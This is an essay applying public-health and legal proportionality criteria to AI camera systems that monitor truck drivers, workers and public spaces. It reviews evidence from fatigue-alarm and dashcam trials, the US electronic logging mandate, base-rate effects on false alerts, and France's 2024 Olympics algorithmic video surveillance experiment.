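# Proportionality tests for AI systems that monitor and constrain people for safety

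## What AI safety monitoring is and where the criteria come from

Safety monitoring is the automated observation of people for the stated purpose of preventing injury, death or violence. Cameras and other sensors now monitor lorry drivers, warehouse staff, pupils and passers-by, and software, often artificial intelligence (AI), flags moments that seem dangerous. Some of these systems also stop people from doing things, for instance by blocking a vehicle or refusing entry to a building. A proportionality test is a list of conditions that a protective measure must meet before its benefits can justify the burden on the people subject to it. Ethicists and health officials developed one set of these conditions for epidemics, and judges developed a similar test for disputes about rights, but neither group was thinking of workplace cameras.

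### The monitoring chain

Seeing Machines' Guardian is a camera system for commercial lorries. A sensor in the cab faces the driver and, according to the company's page for drivers, *Get home safely with Guardian*, sees only the eyes, face and head and has no microphone. The system then classifies the driver's behaviour by a published rule. If the driver's eyes stay closed, or almost closed, for 1.5 seconds or longer above a set speed, it counts a fatigue event. At 90 kilometres an hour, a lorry covers about 37 metres in that time. Looking away from the road for four seconds counts as distraction. The system infers sleepiness from eyelid closure, which is reasonable, but it does not measure sleepiness directly.

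An alarm then sounds and the seat vibrates. Guardian also records the event, and the employer's nominated contacts can open the record through a web portal. Without this record, the process would involve only the driver and the machine, and there would be much less to argue about. Covering the sensor also creates an event that the manager can view.

Analysts working around the clock then review and classify every event, and Seeing Machines promises to notify the fleet manager within minutes of a confirmed fatigue event. The manager decides the consequence, which in Seeing Machines' examples can be telling the driver to take a break or ending the shift. So the same 1.5 seconds might lead to a short break at one firm and lost hours at another. Seeing Machines' *Importance of real time in cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (2025) attributes a significant reduction in fatigue events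 to the feedback that managers receive.

Human review matters because the classification step makes many mistakes. *Semantically-Enhanced Feature Extraction with CLIP and Transformer Networks for Driver Fatigue Detection* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used footage from 4,851 vehicles of a large logistics company, where each alarm sent a six-second clip to a central server. Of more than 25,000 clips, a little over 2,000, or about one in twelve, showed drowsy driving. Most of the rest were presumably false alarms. The researchers gathered the clips to train a better detector, not to audit the fleet, so the proportion is only a rough guide, but they also describe the false alarm rate as high.

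A reviewer may also see a good deal more than the clip. *Threats Detection during Human-Computer Interaction in Driver Monitoring Systems* proposes a screen on which an operator can mark each detected threat as wrong or correct. In the design that *Threats Detection during Human-Computer Interaction in Driver Monitoring Systems* sets out, the same screen lists each driver's name, traffic violations, distance travelled and running total of threats. Single events add up to a file on a person. (The design includes a camera that checks the operator for fatigue, too.)

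In a public place the links are the same, but they connect different people. Australia's fixed roadside cameras, which use little or no AI, are an example. They record where a truck is, which way it is heading and when it passes from one camera to the next. Authorities can then calculate whether the driver broke the rules on rest, and prosecute. The cameras don't wake a sleepy driver, and they may discourage tired drivers from stopping to sleep, according to participants in *I'm Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate*, a study of fatigue rules in trucking. The rules require seven continuous hours of rest in every 24. A tired driver who stops early for a few hours' sleep may no longer have time for the full seven, and the camera times would show it, so some drivers keep driving past the cameras.

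Live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist in real time, sends its alerts to a police officer or security guard. A person who is flagged may learn of the alert only when someone stops them, and everyone else who walked past never learns of it. Unlike the alarm in the cab, which first benefits the person being monitored, an alert on the street nearly always benefits someone else first.

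All of these systems monitor people and leave any action to a person. Others impose a constraint, meaning that the system itself acts to limit what a monitored person can do. The boundary is mostly clear, though car makers build systems that come close to it. Transport Canada's *Driver monitoring* describes systems that pulse the brakes if the driver ignores sounds and lights, which is still a warning. It also describes vehicles that use the monitoring data to help assess whether the driver is available to take over the driving. A lorry that refused to start because its camera system classified the driver as tired would be imposing a constraint. The difference matters mainly because of errors. A false alarm from Guardian startles the driver and takes a minute of an analyst's time, but the same mistake in a system that acts by itself leaves a rested driver stranded, with no analyst to check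 the alarm first.

### Why public health needed its own ethics

Until about 2000, writers on public health ethics mostly drew on medicine. MacDonald, in an introduction to the field, names the four principles they borrowed: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. These suit a doctor and a patient, because the patient who takes the drug also gets the benefit, and can refuse treatment. They help much less when a health officer wants to confine one person to protect others' health.

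Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, addressed exactly this conflict. On one side they put the goals of public health: producing benefits, preventing harms and maximising utility. On the other they put commitments such as liberty, privacy and fairness. They treat none of these as absolute, and they reject fixed rankings in both directions: a rule that health always beats privacy is implausible, and so is a rule that liberty always beats health. They also doubt that anyone could write an algorithm to settle every case. What they offer is five conditions for overriding a commitment such as liberty in the name of public health:

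1. Effectiveness: the infringement will probably protect public health.
2. Proportionality: the probable benefits outweigh the values that the policy infringes.
3. Necessity: the goal requires this policy, and no less morally troubling strategy would do.
4. Least infringement: officials pick the version that restricts liberty least, intrudes on privacy least and discloses least.
5. Public justification: officials explain the infringement to the people it affects, with reasons those people could in principle accept.

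Childress and colleagues illustrate necessity with tuberculosis. If rewards would get patients to finish their treatment, rewards take priority over detention, and anyone who prefers detention carries the burden of proof. In many contexts a good-faith belief with supportable reasons meets that burden, and officials need not try the gentler method first. The group disagreed among themselves about the word "necessity", and philosophers still debate the condition, for example in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*. Childress and colleagues note that with only the first two conditions, the test would become purely utilitarian, or total-welfare reasoning, which judges a measure only by the sum of its gains and losses in well-being. The necessity condition is meant to prevent this.

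### Quarantine as the model case

The Canadian physician Ross Upshur published a shorter list in the same year. Upshur (2003), in *The Ethics of Quarantine*, then applied it to the outbreak of SARS, a new and deadly respiratory infection. Quarantine is a harder case than isolation because isolation separates people who have symptoms, while quarantine separates people who feel well but have had contact with the disease, usually for as long as the infection might take to show.

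Upshur's harm principle, which comes from John Stuart Mill, requires that other people would suffer clear and measurable harm if nobody intervened. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so it can never justify quarantine, however deadly it is. Officials must also use the least restrictive means, which during SARS meant asking people to quarantine before ordering them to. Around 30,000 people in the Toronto area went into quarantine during the outbreak, and the city's health department reported issuing only 22 mandatory orders. Even if the true number was ten times higher, as Upshur allows, fewer than one person in a hundred needed an order.

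The third principle, reciprocity, has no counterpart among the five conditions above. A society that asks people to give up liberty for the good of others owes them help in doing so. For Upshur, this means food, shelter, psychological support and accommodation at work, with no discrimination and no penalty for having complied. He went further in his original paper, in passages quoted in *Adapted Summary of a Public Health Ethics Framework* (2016) by NCCHPP, a Canadian public health policy centre, where he wrote that those who impose burdens should compensate for them. The last principle is transparency, which requires a clear public case for the measure and a process of appeal.

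Upshur deliberately leaves effectiveness off his list, calling it a "double-edged sword". When SARS reached Toronto, nobody knew the organism, the incubation period or how it spread, and a health officer who waited for proof that quarantine worked would have let people die. Upshur thought it was better to have to defend an unnecessary quarantine afterwards. His argument is fair for new epidemics but seems poor for most safety monitoring. Drowsy driving, for example, is an old hazard, and fleets can compare crash counts with and without cameras before they equip every cab.

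The harm principle also applies less clearly to monitoring in a lorry cab than in a hospital ward. A lorry driver who falls asleep can kill other people but may just as easily be the only one who dies, and Guardian's maker promises drivers that it will protect both their own lives and the lives of others on the road. Childress and colleagues regard coercion that protects competent adults from their own choices as very difficult to justify in a liberal democracy. They warn that officials may stretch "harm to others" to avoid admitting to such coercion. A heavy lorry on a public road endangers others enough for the harm principle to apply, but a warehouse worker whose sensor flags their lifting technique mostly does not.

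### The legal test

Lawyers had addressed some of these questions earlier. The *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (United Nations, 1985), which a group of experts drafted in 1984, interpret the clauses that let governments limit rights under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A "necessary" limitation must respond to a pressing public or social need, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate to that aim. The state must use means no more restrictive than the purpose requires, and it bears the burden of justifying the limitation. Two other provisions are directly relevant to cameras. The public health ground includes measures to prevent injury as well as disease, so it covers crashes. A government also may not apply a limitation for any purpose other than the one for which the law prescribed it, which would rule out many secondary uses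 of stored footage.

Courts in many countries use a four-step proportionality test, which began in constitutional law with a 1958 German judgment about pharmacies. *Proportionality* (Möller, 2012) sets out the steps. A policy that interferes with a right must pursue a legitimate goal. It must be suitable, meaning that it contributes to the goal at least slightly. It must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive alternative is equally effective. Finally, in the balancing step, it must not place a disproportionate burden on the person whose right it limits. *An ABC on proportionality* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013) explains that British judges took their version from a 1986 Canadian case, *R v Oakes*.

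The word "proportionality" has several meanings. Lawyers use it for the whole test and also, in a narrow sense, for the last step. Childress and colleagues use it only for the weighing of benefits against burdens, while Upshur in 2003 used it as another name for least restrictive means. "Balancing" is a less ambiguous word for the weighing.

| Question | Legal test | Childress and colleagues | Upshur |
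|---|---|---|---|
| Is the aim of the right kind? | Legitimate aim | Taken as given: public health | Harm principle |
| Does the measure work? | Suitability | Effectiveness | None |
| Would something gentler do? | Necessity | Necessity, least infringement | Least restrictive means |
| Do the benefits outweigh the burdens? | Balancing | Proportionality | None |
| What do the burdened people get in return? | None | None | Reciprocity |
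| Do those affected get open reasons? | No separate step | Public justification | Transparency |

*The ethics of community water fluoridation*, which compares the same two ethical lists, finds much overlap in their meaning. That is right about gentler alternatives and openness, but the other rows differ more than they appear to, starting with the second. Childress and colleagues require that a measure will probably work. The legal suitability test can require less. In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a case about sanctions on a businessman with alleged links to the Russian elite, the UK Supreme Court majority held that the government needed to show only some plausible contribution to its aim. Lord Leggatt dissented because he saw no rational connection between freezing this man's assets and restraining Russia. The sanctions were a response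 to a war, and judges might well apply a stricter test to a camera scheme. Still, a measure with a plausible but unlikely benefit could pass the legal suitability test and fail the ethical effectiveness test.

The legal test has no criterion that matches reciprocity. Courts can consider support for the burdened person when balancing, as in *Shvidler*, where the majority found the balance fair partly because a licensing system could still meet the family's core needs. But in balancing, support counts because it lightens the burden, and once the court finds the balance fair, it requires nothing more. Under reciprocity, people who bear the burden of a fully justified measure can still be owed something in return. The closest provision in the Siracusa Principles is a duty, after an emergency ends, to compensate people who suffered injustice, which would not cover someone who spent two weeks in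 a just quarantine.

Together, the two ethical lists give six criteria for judging safety monitoring: effectiveness, necessity, least restriction (necessity applied to liberty and privacy), balancing, reciprocity and public justification. The harm principle remains as a secondary question about the aim of the monitoring.

### Two differences from infection control

Applying these quarantine criteria to cameras assumes that the cases are alike, but they differ in two respects. Health officers have a reason to quarantine a particular person, who has at least had contact with the disease, although *Ethics and public health emergencies* (2007) points out that the vast majority of people in quarantine typically never fall ill. Cameras watch a lorry driver throughout every shift because some drivers sometimes fall asleep, and facial recognition scans people on a street only because they walked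 down it.

The closer analogy is probably screening, where officials test many people to find a few. Childress and colleagues discuss screening at length, and their conditions favour selective programmes over universal ones, and voluntary programmes over mandatory ones, wherever the less intrusive kind would achieve the goal. NCCHPP notes that Upshur's framework does not cover screening and prevention programmes, so anyone who applies his reciprocity principle to monitoring is extending it beyond the limits he set and needs to justify doing so.

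The other difference is who does the monitoring. A health officer has little to gain personally from confining anybody, whereas a haulage firm may gain quite a lot from cameras. Seeing Machines' *World-Leading Driver Fatigue and Distraction Technology* cites tax benefits and insurance incentives for fleets, such as adjusted premiums, along with the safety case. The firm also acquires a video record of its staff. The legal tests bind it only loosely, because they developed as limits on governments. Childress and colleagues observe that private groups do not have to justify themselves to the political public as a state does, though they think such groups still owe people respect for their autonomy and privacy.

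Employers are not necessarily worse monitors than states. Participants in *I'm Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate* strongly supported in-house monitoring of fatigue, and 23 of them argued against the government's roadside cameras. Crashes cost a fleet money, so its interests partly align with those of its drivers. How closely they align may depend on whether drivers have any say. NHVR's *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector*, a research report from Australia's heavy vehicle regulator, stresses that management should introduce these systems collaboratively with drivers, not simply mandate them.

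## Effectiveness: evidence from drivers and other monitored workers

A safety monitoring system is effective if it probably reduces the harm it is meant to prevent, compared with what would have happened without it. For cameras in truck cabs, that harm is crashes that injure or kill people, but much of the published evidence is not about those crashes.

Companies that sell these systems make claims about detection, behaviour and harm, and buyers often confuse them. Work Truck's *VTTI Study* reports Nauto's claim about detection, which is that alerts from its cab cameras had a success rate of up to 100% with distracted drivers in a test at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI). Geotab (2025) announced that spoken warnings from its new dashcam had helped to cut tailgating by 90% and phone use by 95% in a pilot, which is a claim about behaviour. Samsara reports a crash rate about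 75% lower after 30 months at large fleets that use its full system, which is a claim about harm, the only kind that can satisfy the criterion.

Drivers can ignore correct alerts, or give up habits that had little to do with crashes. NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety, lists as a question for future research whether drivers who brake hard more often also crash more often. Motive, another camera company, has some data on this. In CCJ's *Report shows driver behavior is top factor in collisions*, drivers who had a collision in October 2025 were 25% more likely than others to corner hard or swerve, but only 7% more likely to speed. On those figures, fewer speeding alerts would be weak evidence of fewer collisions, though speed also makes collisions worse, which a count of collisions doesn't measure.

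### What a fair comparison needs

The simplest evidence compares the number of crashes before and after a firm installs cameras, and it is most misleading when the firm has just had a bad year. Suppose a depot averages ten crashes a year but has fifteen in one year through bad luck, and the manager then buys cameras. The next year the depot will probably have about ten crashes even if the cameras do nothing, so they will seem to have cut crashes by a third. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is a serious problem here because runs of crashes prompt firms to buy cameras.

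Fatigue events can fall for reasons unrelated to the monitoring system. *Fatigue among heavy vehicle drivers* analyzes Guardian camera data from more than 140,000 shifts, and 63% of the fatigue events happened between 6pm and 6am. A firm that moved some deliveries to the daytime would therefore see fewer events with or without an alarm. A control group of similar drivers who work through the same months without the system makes it possible to estimate how many events would have happened anyway, and the estimate is more reliable if drivers are assigned at random.

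A harder problem is that people adapt to what a sensor measures, so the measurements can improve faster than safety does. Many dashcams start recording when the vehicle moves suddenly. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) explains that drivers learn to "drive softer" and so trigger fewer recordings, though they may still be using their phones.

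Drivers may also behave better during the baseline period if they know the camera is there. VTTI researchers avoided this problem in a study of oil-field workers because a vendor had installed the sensors without telling the drivers. After the firm revealed the monitoring and coached the drivers, speeding fell by 60% and aggressive driving by 50%, according to Claims Journal's *Study Shows Monitoring Plus Coaching Can Cut Risky Driving in Half* (2020). Secret monitoring gives a more accurate baseline, but it is hard to reconcile with the criterion of public justification.

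### Coaching and warning lights

Hickman and Hanowski (2011), in *Use of a video monitoring approach to reduce at-risk driving behaviors*, tested DriveCam at two US trucking firms. The camera saved twelve seconds of video around each sharp manoeuvre and flashed a light to tell the driver, and safety managers later reviewed the worst clips with the driver. Each firm fitted 50 trucks. The cameras recorded for four weeks with the light off and no coaching, then for thirteen weeks with both the light and coaching. Among the 36 drivers who finished the trial at the long-haul firm, recorded events fell by 38%, from 1.9 to 1.2 per 10,000 miles. Among the 41 who finished at the short-haul firm, they fell by 52%, from 4.0 to 1.9. The US trucking regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), funded the study, and its 2010 report, *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving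 Behavior Management System*, gives the details.

The trial had no control group and recorded only seven collisions, three in about 450,000 miles before coaching began and four in about 1.8 million miles after. Collisions per mile fell by two-thirds, but if coaching had no effect, chance would still produce a split at least that favourable about 15% of the time. The fall in severe events was not statistically significant at either firm. So the trial is decent evidence about behaviour but very weak evidence about crashes. VTTI (2014) nevertheless used the trial's results to estimate the safety benefits of putting DriveCam in every heavy truck and bus in the country, which requires assuming that crashes fall along with risky events.

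Bell and colleagues, several of them at NIOSH, ran a stronger test through a partnership with the CDC Foundation. An unnamed vendor supplied the cameras and scored the videos. The trial followed 625 drivers and 315 vehicles for about two years at 20 sites of two companies, a local haulier and an oil-field service firm. Some sites began with a cab light that flashed after a harsh manoeuvre and later added coaching by supervisors. Other sites started with both and then dropped the coaching. Control sites got neither, but every site saw a weekly chart of its drivers' collective performance. Only the oil-field sites were randomly assigned to groups.

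At the coached sites, the share of clips that showed seriously risky driving fell by 43%, from 10.5% to 6.0%. The share also fell by 22% at the control sites, from 12.6% to 9.8%, so perhaps half of the improvement would have happened anyway. A before-and-after study with no control group would have reported the full 43%. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of risky driving during coaching were 0.52 times what the control group's trend would predict (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.82). The raw counts give a weaker ratio, about 0.72, but unlike the model they don't account for repeated clips from the same vehicle. For the lights alone, the ratio was 0.86, with an interval of 0.51 to 1.43, which is consistent with no effect.

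This is probably the most useful result in the older literature, because it separates the effect of the device from the effect of what managers do with it. Every driver lost the same privacy to the camera and light whether or not a supervisor coached them, but without coaching the benefit was too small to detect. With coaching, the improvement in overall risky driving lasted after the feedback stopped, though the improvement in seat belt use did not clearly last. It is unknown whether anyone avoided an injury, because the vendor declined to score collisions over liability concerns and the analysis leaves them out.

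### Fatigue alarms

Seeing Machines still circulates a summary of a 2017 study of its Guardian system by Michael Fitzharris and three co-authors. They analysed about five years of data from one large Australian freight company. Its trucks ran first with the system silent, then with alarms for the driver, and then with alarms plus an immediate call to the company. Alarms alone cut verified fatigue events by 66%, and alarms with calls cut them by about 95%.

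Those effects are very large, but the design leaves some doubt about their size. The study had no separate control group, and its data contained no crashes. The silent baseline came from 16 trucks in a fleet that grew to 342, though the researchers found similar reductions in those 16 alone. The company already had a strong safety programme and introduced new material on fatigue and health at about the time the baseline began. Seeing Machines paid for the research, its staff verified the events, and one co-author worked for it.

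A randomised trial has since produced a smaller estimate of the alarms' effect. *The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue* (2025), from the Australian motoring organisation NRMA, describes the trial, which was part of an Australian Automobile Association research programme. Fleet drivers drove with or without working alarms. Guardian's alarms were associated with 55% fewer fatigue events, 48% less hard braking and 34% less hard cornering. Optalert, a rival product, cut critical drowsiness events by more than half, and its drivers chose to nap more often although nobody had told them to. The extra naps are encouraging because a nap reduces sleepiness, whereas an alarm only wakes a driver for a moment.

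The same programme shows that one product's results are a poor guide to another's. On a test track, the system built into a Subaru caught about 10% of severe lapses in driving, with a false alarm rate of 33%. A steering wheel meant to read the driver's heart rate raised no fatigue alarms, because drivers kept moving their hands.

None of this work counted crashes, but it allows a rough estimate of the effect on them. In FMCSA's study of the causes of truck crashes, failures such as falling asleep accounted for about 12% of the crashes attributed to the truck driver. NRMA estimates that about one in five Australian crashes involves fatigue. If an alarm halves fatigue events, and fatigue crashes fall by the same proportion, total crashes would fall by roughly 6% to 10%, which is a worthwhile reduction but far smaller than the percentages in the advertisements.

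### AI dashcams

The newest products use AI to detect phones, seat belts and following distance as well as closed eyes. Samsara's report on them draws on more than 2,600 fleets over their first 30 months as customers, according to FreightWaves' *AI safety solutions see 73% reduction in crash rates, Samsara report*. Construction Equipment's *Study Shows Big Safety Gains With A.I., Dual Cameras* reports that large fleets with cameras facing both ways, in-cab alerts and coaching cut their crash rate by 73%, compared with 37% for large fleets overall. Harsh driving events fell by 69% and phone use by 96%, according to TruckNews' *Report validates safety benefits of AI-enabled dash cams*.

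The headline figure, a 73% fall, does at least measure crashes. But Samsara produced the analysis from its own customers' data, and each fleet chose how much of the system to buy. A firm that pays for the full package and makes time to coach its drivers probably takes safety more seriously in other ways too, such as hiring and maintenance. The 37% figure does not remove this problem, because it also comes from Samsara's customers rather than from fleets without cameras. A 73% fall seems too large to be due entirely to selection and luck, but the published comparison cannot show how much of it the cameras caused.

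Independent studies have mostly measured driver behaviour rather than crashes. UC San Diego TREDS, a road safety research centre, used FMCSA funding to test alerts that warn truck drivers of roadworks ahead. Across more than 228,000 visits to 4,080 work zones, drivers who got the alerts slowed down significantly more than a control group who did not. The trucking industry's own researchers seem to regard the effect of driver-facing cameras on crashes as an open question. Heavy Duty Trucking's *ATRI Wants Motor Carriers for Driver-Facing Camera Study* reports that the American Transportation Research Institute, the research arm of the American Trucking Associations, is looking for fleets for a new study. The institute will measure crashes and safety scores before and after the cameras are installed, according to Carrier Atlas' *ATRI Launches Driver-Facing Camera Study, Seeks Fleet Participants*.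 Unless it also recruits fleets without cameras, regression to the mean will remain a possible explanation for any change it finds.

### The electronic logging mandate

The best evidence on how driver monitoring affects crashes comes from electronic logging devices, which record when a truck moves and use little or no AI. US truckers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window. For decades they recorded their hours on paper, which was easy to falsify. FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015) required nearly all of them to use the devices. Enforcement began on 18 December 2017, with tougher penalties from 1 April 2018. The government expected the rule to prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year, according to Walton College's *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*.

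Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, found a control group in the industry itself. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers took eight of these carriers and compared them with small firms, using four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another:

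effect = (small firms after − small firms before) − (large firms after − large firms before)

Anything that affected all truckers alike, such as the weather or the state of the economy, drops out.

Electronic logging devices (ELDs) improved drivers' compliance with the hours rules a great deal, so they worked if that was their purpose. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, in MH&L News, reports that before the mandate, inspectors found an intentional violation of the hours rules in 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators. The share fell to 8.0% under light enforcement and 6.0% under strict enforcement.

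Weekly crashes among owner-operators were 11.6% higher in 2018 than in the same months of 2017, while the large carriers had a slight drop that was not statistically significant. Small firms still had not improved relative to large ones after allowing for freight volume and the number of registered carriers. Scott and colleagues are confident that crashes at small firms did not fall, but say only that they "may have increased".

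Meanwhile, unsafe driving went up. Inspectors recorded an average of 248 unsafe driving violations a week among owner-operators in 2017, such as speeding and following too closely, and 356 a week in 2018, an increase of 43%. Violations rose 19% for firms with two to six trucks and 6.5% for the large carriers. Walton College gives the paper's estimate for single-truck firms as 26%, presumably after more adjustment. If inspectors had simply written more speeding tickets because they had fewer hours violations to write up, the large carriers' figures should have jumped too.

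The way truckers are paid explains this. Most are paid for what they deliver, often by the mile, so a day's income depends on hours driven multiplied by average speed. A driver might once have covered 660 miles in 12 hours at 55 miles an hour and logged only 11 hours. To cover the same distance in 11 hours with an honest log, that driver must average 60 miles an hour. Long waits at loading docks make this worse, especially for small firms, which can't afford to leave spare trailers at their customers' sites. Balthrop told Heavy Duty Trucking that drivers were "rushing more to get the loads done in that hard window". Criminologists use the term offence displacement when people who can no longer break one rule break another that is less closely watched. Trading long hours for unsafe driving is a bad exchange if, as Walton College notes, research links unsafe driving to fatal truck crashes more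 strongly than it links fatigue to them.

The trucking industry has disputed how people read this result. Writing for an association of truckload carriers, Heller and Sanner object in *Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety* to press coverage that treated fewer crashes and less speeding as the overarching goal of the mandate. They have a point about what a logging device can do, since it records only hours. But the government justified the burden by forecasting that the mandate would prevent crashes, so the mandate's effectiveness has to be judged by its effect on crashes. A better objection is that the data end less than nine months after enforcement began, and drivers, shippers and pay rates may have adjusted since. FreightWaves reports that fatal truck crashes per mile rose by 5.4% nationally from 2016 to 2020, but without a control group, that figure can't show what effect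 the mandate had.

The researchers recommended more flexible hours rules, which would reduce the pressure while keeping the accurate record. FMCSA has since moved in that direction. Its *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026) announces two pilot programmes to study whether drivers with more control over their schedules are safer. The logging mandate remains, with an exemption for trucks from before the 2000 model year.

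### Harm from the monitoring itself

Besides the harm that displacement does to drivers and other road users, monitoring can harm the monitored person directly. In a meta-analysis in *Personnel Psychology*, Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples of people under electronic performance monitoring, which includes call recording and computer logging. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but found that it increases stress whatever form it takes. Most of this research concerns output rather than injuries, so it does not contradict the driving trials. Employers should still count stress as an expected harm of monitoring.

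How much stress monitoring causes depends partly on the system. In the Australian trial, drivers who had used Guardian found it less of a privacy worry but more of a hindrance than they had expected. Managers also matter. Walton College's *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?*, which draws on interviews with 25 managers, warns that drivers may avoid a poorly integrated system, or rely on it too much and become less vigilant.

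Physical injury is a concern mainly where monitoring sets the pace of work. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the research on digital surveillance of workers and reported that monitoring can warn workers of a health problem but can also push them to move faster and get hurt. The best-known dispute is about Amazon's warehouses, where handheld scanners time the work. A Senate committee's 2024 report described an internal Amazon study that linked faster work with more injuries. Amazon rejects the report's conclusions and says the internal analysis was flawed.

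Pace tracking differs from safety monitoring because its stated purpose is output. But a camera or scanner installed for safety can easily time people too, and a worker monitored for both lifting technique and speed faces the same problem as the truckers. Bending the knees takes longer, so if the employer rewards speed more than technique, workers may lift better while the sensor is recording but put more total strain on their backs.

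### What an employer would have to show

An employer who wants to justify cab cameras should begin by naming the injury they are meant to prevent and counting how often it happens per mile at depots with and without cameras. A firm that can't install all the cameras at once can easily make this comparison fair by drawing lots for the order in which depots get them and using the depots still waiting as the control group.

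A trial needs enough collisions to detect an effect reliably. In Hickman and Hanowski's trial, trucks had roughly three collisions per million miles and each covered about 93,000 miles a year. At those rates, reliably detecting a system that halves collisions would take about 160 trucks with cameras and 160 without, for a year. Many large fleets could run a trial that size. A fatigue alarm that prevents 10% of collisions would need about 5,000 trucks in each group. Deaths are so rare that only insurers or regulators, pooling data from many firms, could study them directly.

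Demanding such a trial from every haulier would be unreasonable, since the criterion requires only that a measure will probably work. A small firm can rely on other people's evidence if its own system resembles the one studied. Randomised evidence that fatigue alarms reduce fatigue events, together with the obvious danger of sleeping at the wheel, seems enough to make a modest benefit probable. The case for scoring drivers on harsh braking is weaker, because that behaviour is less strongly linked to crashes. A firm that buys cameras but never coaches anyone cannot cite trials in which coaching produced most of the benefit. NHVR, the Australian regulator, has asked vendors for more information about how their devices have been proven effective, which would make it easier for firms to rely on existing evidence.

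Finally, the employer would have to look for harm that the system does not monitor. A fleet operator would have to track speeding, near misses, sick leave and resignations, as well as the events its cameras record. It would also have to check its pay scheme before installing the system, because a firm that pays by the mile and then strictly limits hours has good reason to expect its drivers to speed up.

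## Effectiveness in public places: cameras on streets, roads and schools

Fatigue is common enough among lorry drivers for a fleet to count cases of it. Very few people entering a stadium or a school are carrying a weapon, which limits what a camera can achieve there, even with very good software.

### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

Someone who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be true. The answer depends on the prevalence of the danger (the share of people who present it), the detection rate (the share of dangerous people the system flags) and the false alarm rate (the share of harmless people it flags):

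share of alerts that are true = (prevalence × detection rate) / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate)

Suppose 100,000 people pass a weapon-detection camera and 10 of them carry a weapon. The system flags 90% of the armed people and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It produces 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones (99,990 × 0.001), so only about 8% of its alerts (9 of 109) are true. A vendor could still truthfully advertise it as 99.9% accurate, because it classifies about 99.9% of all the people who pass correctly.

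If the system caught all ten armed people, the share of true alerts would rise to only 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 instead would raise it to 47%. If only one person in 100,000 carried a weapon, which may be closer to the truth in many places, fewer than 1% of the original system's alerts would be true. The same arithmetic applies to live facial recognition, because few passers-by are on any watchlist.

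A system with a low share of true alerts can still be useful, depending on how the alerts are checked. If one alert in twelve is true and staff can check each by glancing at a screen, finding a weapon takes twelve glances, which is well worth the effort. But if armed police respond to every alert, eleven harmless people face drawn guns for each person who is carrying a weapon.

The formula also leaves out the tenth armed person, whom the system missed. Operators see every false alarm but not the misses, so nobody knows the detection rate unless somebody looks for misses.

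### The French experiment

France tested algorithmic video surveillance, in which software analyses camera images in real time and alerts an operator, at the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games. The national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, so nobody sees most of the images live. A law of May 2023 allowed the software within limits that two senators, Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), describe in *Rapport d'information*. The software could serve only to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. It could not use facial recognition or connect to other databases, and no decision about an individual could be based on an alert alone. The local prefect, who represents the state, had to authorise each use, for up to a month at a time.

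A decree listed eight types of event that the software could look for:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden zone
- a person on the ground after a fall
- sudden crowd movements
- excessive crowd density
- fires

The Paris police, SNCF and RATP, which runs the Paris metro, used software from Wintics, and the city of Cannes used software from Videtics. The four participants ran the software on about 800 cameras at some thirty events, at a total cost of about €0.9 million.

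The law also created an evaluation committee (Comité d'évaluation) with an independent chair, although the organisations that used the software had seats on it and supplied most of the numbers. The committee reported its findings in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The table gives the main counts. An alert is "wrong" if the event the software reported had not happened.

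| Operator and period | Event type | Alerts | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 42 | 10% |
| | Wrong direction | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| | Fire | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| | Crowd movement | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| RATP, Olympics | Forbidden zone | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| | Crowd density | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| SNCF, 56 days | Forbidden zone | 893 | 233 | 26% |
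| | Abandoned object | 629 | 423 | 67% |

The table counts an alert as correct even if it reports something that presents no danger, which for safety purposes is a false alarm. For example, the software is right to report a maintenance worker on the tracks, because the worker is in a forbidden zone, but nobody needs to act. The software did well by this measure on everything except bags and fires, yet RATP judged only 14 of its 2,085 alerts relevant to operations, less than 1%. Of SNCF's 270 alerts about abandoned objects during the Olympics, 168 were wrong, usually because the software had mistaken station furniture, a puddle or a reflection for luggage. Another 81 correctly reported cleaning equipment. The remaining 21, or 8%, were relevant, about the same share as in the stadium example.

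Results were worse at the Cannes film festival, where the software raised 37,194 alarms. Operators reviewed 25,639 of them, none of which required an officer to go and look, and left the other 11,555 unreviewed. Results improved at later events in Cannes, after the city chose lower, better-placed cameras and raised the threshold for an alert.

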